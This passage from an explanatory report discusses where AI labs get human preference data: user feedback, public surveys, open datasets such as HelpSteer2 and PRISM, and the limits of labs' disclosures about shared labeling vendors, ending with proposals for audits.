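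It isn't clear that rubrics give better judgments than comparisons, either. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested both methods on answers of different quality and notes that widely varying rubric scores don't necessarily separate good answers from bad ones. People's direct preferences favored the better answers, but those answers also tended to be longer. Under one assumption, length was associated with about 66% of the preferences' margin over chance.

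### Asking users and the public

Labs can collect feedback from their chatbots' users instead of paid labelers. Users know what they wanted from an answer, and their feedback costs the lab very little. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a system for collecting comparisons from ordinary users, with built-in quality control. Anthropic already trains on some feedback that users submit and on chats that they allow it to use, according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). It may also use data from its employees' work with unreleased models.

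Feedback from its own users would make a lab less dependent on vendors for everyday questions, and two labs' users are probably less alike than two groups of contractors from one vendor. But users who ask about a drug often can't tell whether the answer is right, and people tend to reward flattery. Users who give feedback may also differ from those who don't.

Labs have also consulted the public on what their models should do. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people from around the world, who judged how its models should behave in difficult cases. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behavior it intends, and revised parts of the document in response. Lambert notes that Anthropic has experimented with training models on principles written by outside groups.

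These exercises address the problem that labelers don't represent the people who use the models. But they cover broad rules rather than individual answers, so they can't replace the thousands of judgments that training needs. The samples are also small. A random sample of 1,000 people can measure an evenly split opinion to within about 3 percentage points, but if the sample has 50 people from each of 20 countries, the margin for each country is about 14 points.

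A survey also doesn't give the public any control. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which objections to accept. Public control would require something like Coyne's authority role, in which a representative group acts as a "mini-legislature". Even then, outsiders would need to know whether the labelers' guidelines included the agreed rules. Lambert points out that nobody outside OpenAI can see how its Model Spec affects the data it collects.

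### Open preference data

Public datasets let a small lab train a model without negotiating with a vendor, and they let researchers look for errors. But they may come from the same labelers that vendors use. Lambert writes that NVIDIA's HelpSteer line of work includes human preference data from Scale AI. If many labs train on one popular dataset, its faults will also spread more widely than those in data that one lab buys for itself.

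Many datasets leave out information that outsiders need to study shared errors. Jha found that HelpSteer2 contains average scores without identifying who gave them. PRISM identifies its participants, but each conversation has only one, so researchers can't see how two people would judge the same answers. Publishing anonymous labeler IDs and having several people judge some of the items would fix this fairly cheaply.

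Open comparisons also go out of date, like any preference data. If its vendor's contract allowed publication, a lab could still release a sample of its own comparisons for research after a year's delay, when they would reveal less about its current plans.

### What labs disclose

Outsiders can't currently work out which labs share labelers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. Three questions deal directly with human-made data, covering its five largest sources, the instructions people received, and the workers' pay, location and protections. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and a different set of companies may explain part of the drop, but Wan and colleagues found that training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about.

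The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic confirms that it used preference data and obtained private datasets from third parties. It describes those datasets only as "covering diverse domains and content types". The official form calls for companies to list such datasets only if they are already publicly known, and it has no question about labelers, so a lab can complete it without revealing how many vendors it uses.

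Guidance on buying data work has focused on how companies treat workers. In its sourcing guidelines, the nonprofit Partnership on AI asks buyers to pay labelers at least a local living wage, test tasks beforehand and give clear instructions. Anthropic says its procurement contracts include standards for workers' wellbeing. Partnership on AI also finds that model providers haven't published research on worker abuse and the risks of how they source labor. Better conditions might improve the labels, but the guidelines and contract standards don't address several labs' reliance on the same vendor.

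A lab could reveal much more without publishing its guidelines:

| What the lab could publish | What outsiders could learn | Risk to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Each vendor's share of its human labels | How much labs' suppliers overlap | Rivals and hackers learn whom to target |
| Labelers' countries, ages and languages, and the share of labels from the busiest tenth | Whether a small or narrow group dominates | Low, if the figures are totals |
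| Disagreement within and between vendors | Whether a second vendor adds variety | Low |
| The share of labels from AI judges, and which models it used | Whether several labs rely on similar judges | Rivals learn something about its methods |

Disagreement rates are hard to interpret without the exact question labelers were asked. Coyne contrasts asking which answer best fits company policy with asking whether most people would find an answer offensive. Labelers could reasonably answer the two questions differently, so a lab should publish the wording along with the rates.

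Labs have a good reason to keep their vendors' names secret, but they could disclose the names to an independent auditor. The auditor could collect each lab's purchase records, calculate how much of its data comes from vendors that also serve its competitors, and publish only the totals. If vendors supplied anonymous labeler IDs that stayed the same across projects, the auditor could also count how many people had worked for more than one lab. This count would be a minimum, because people who use different accounts at different vendors would be harder to match.
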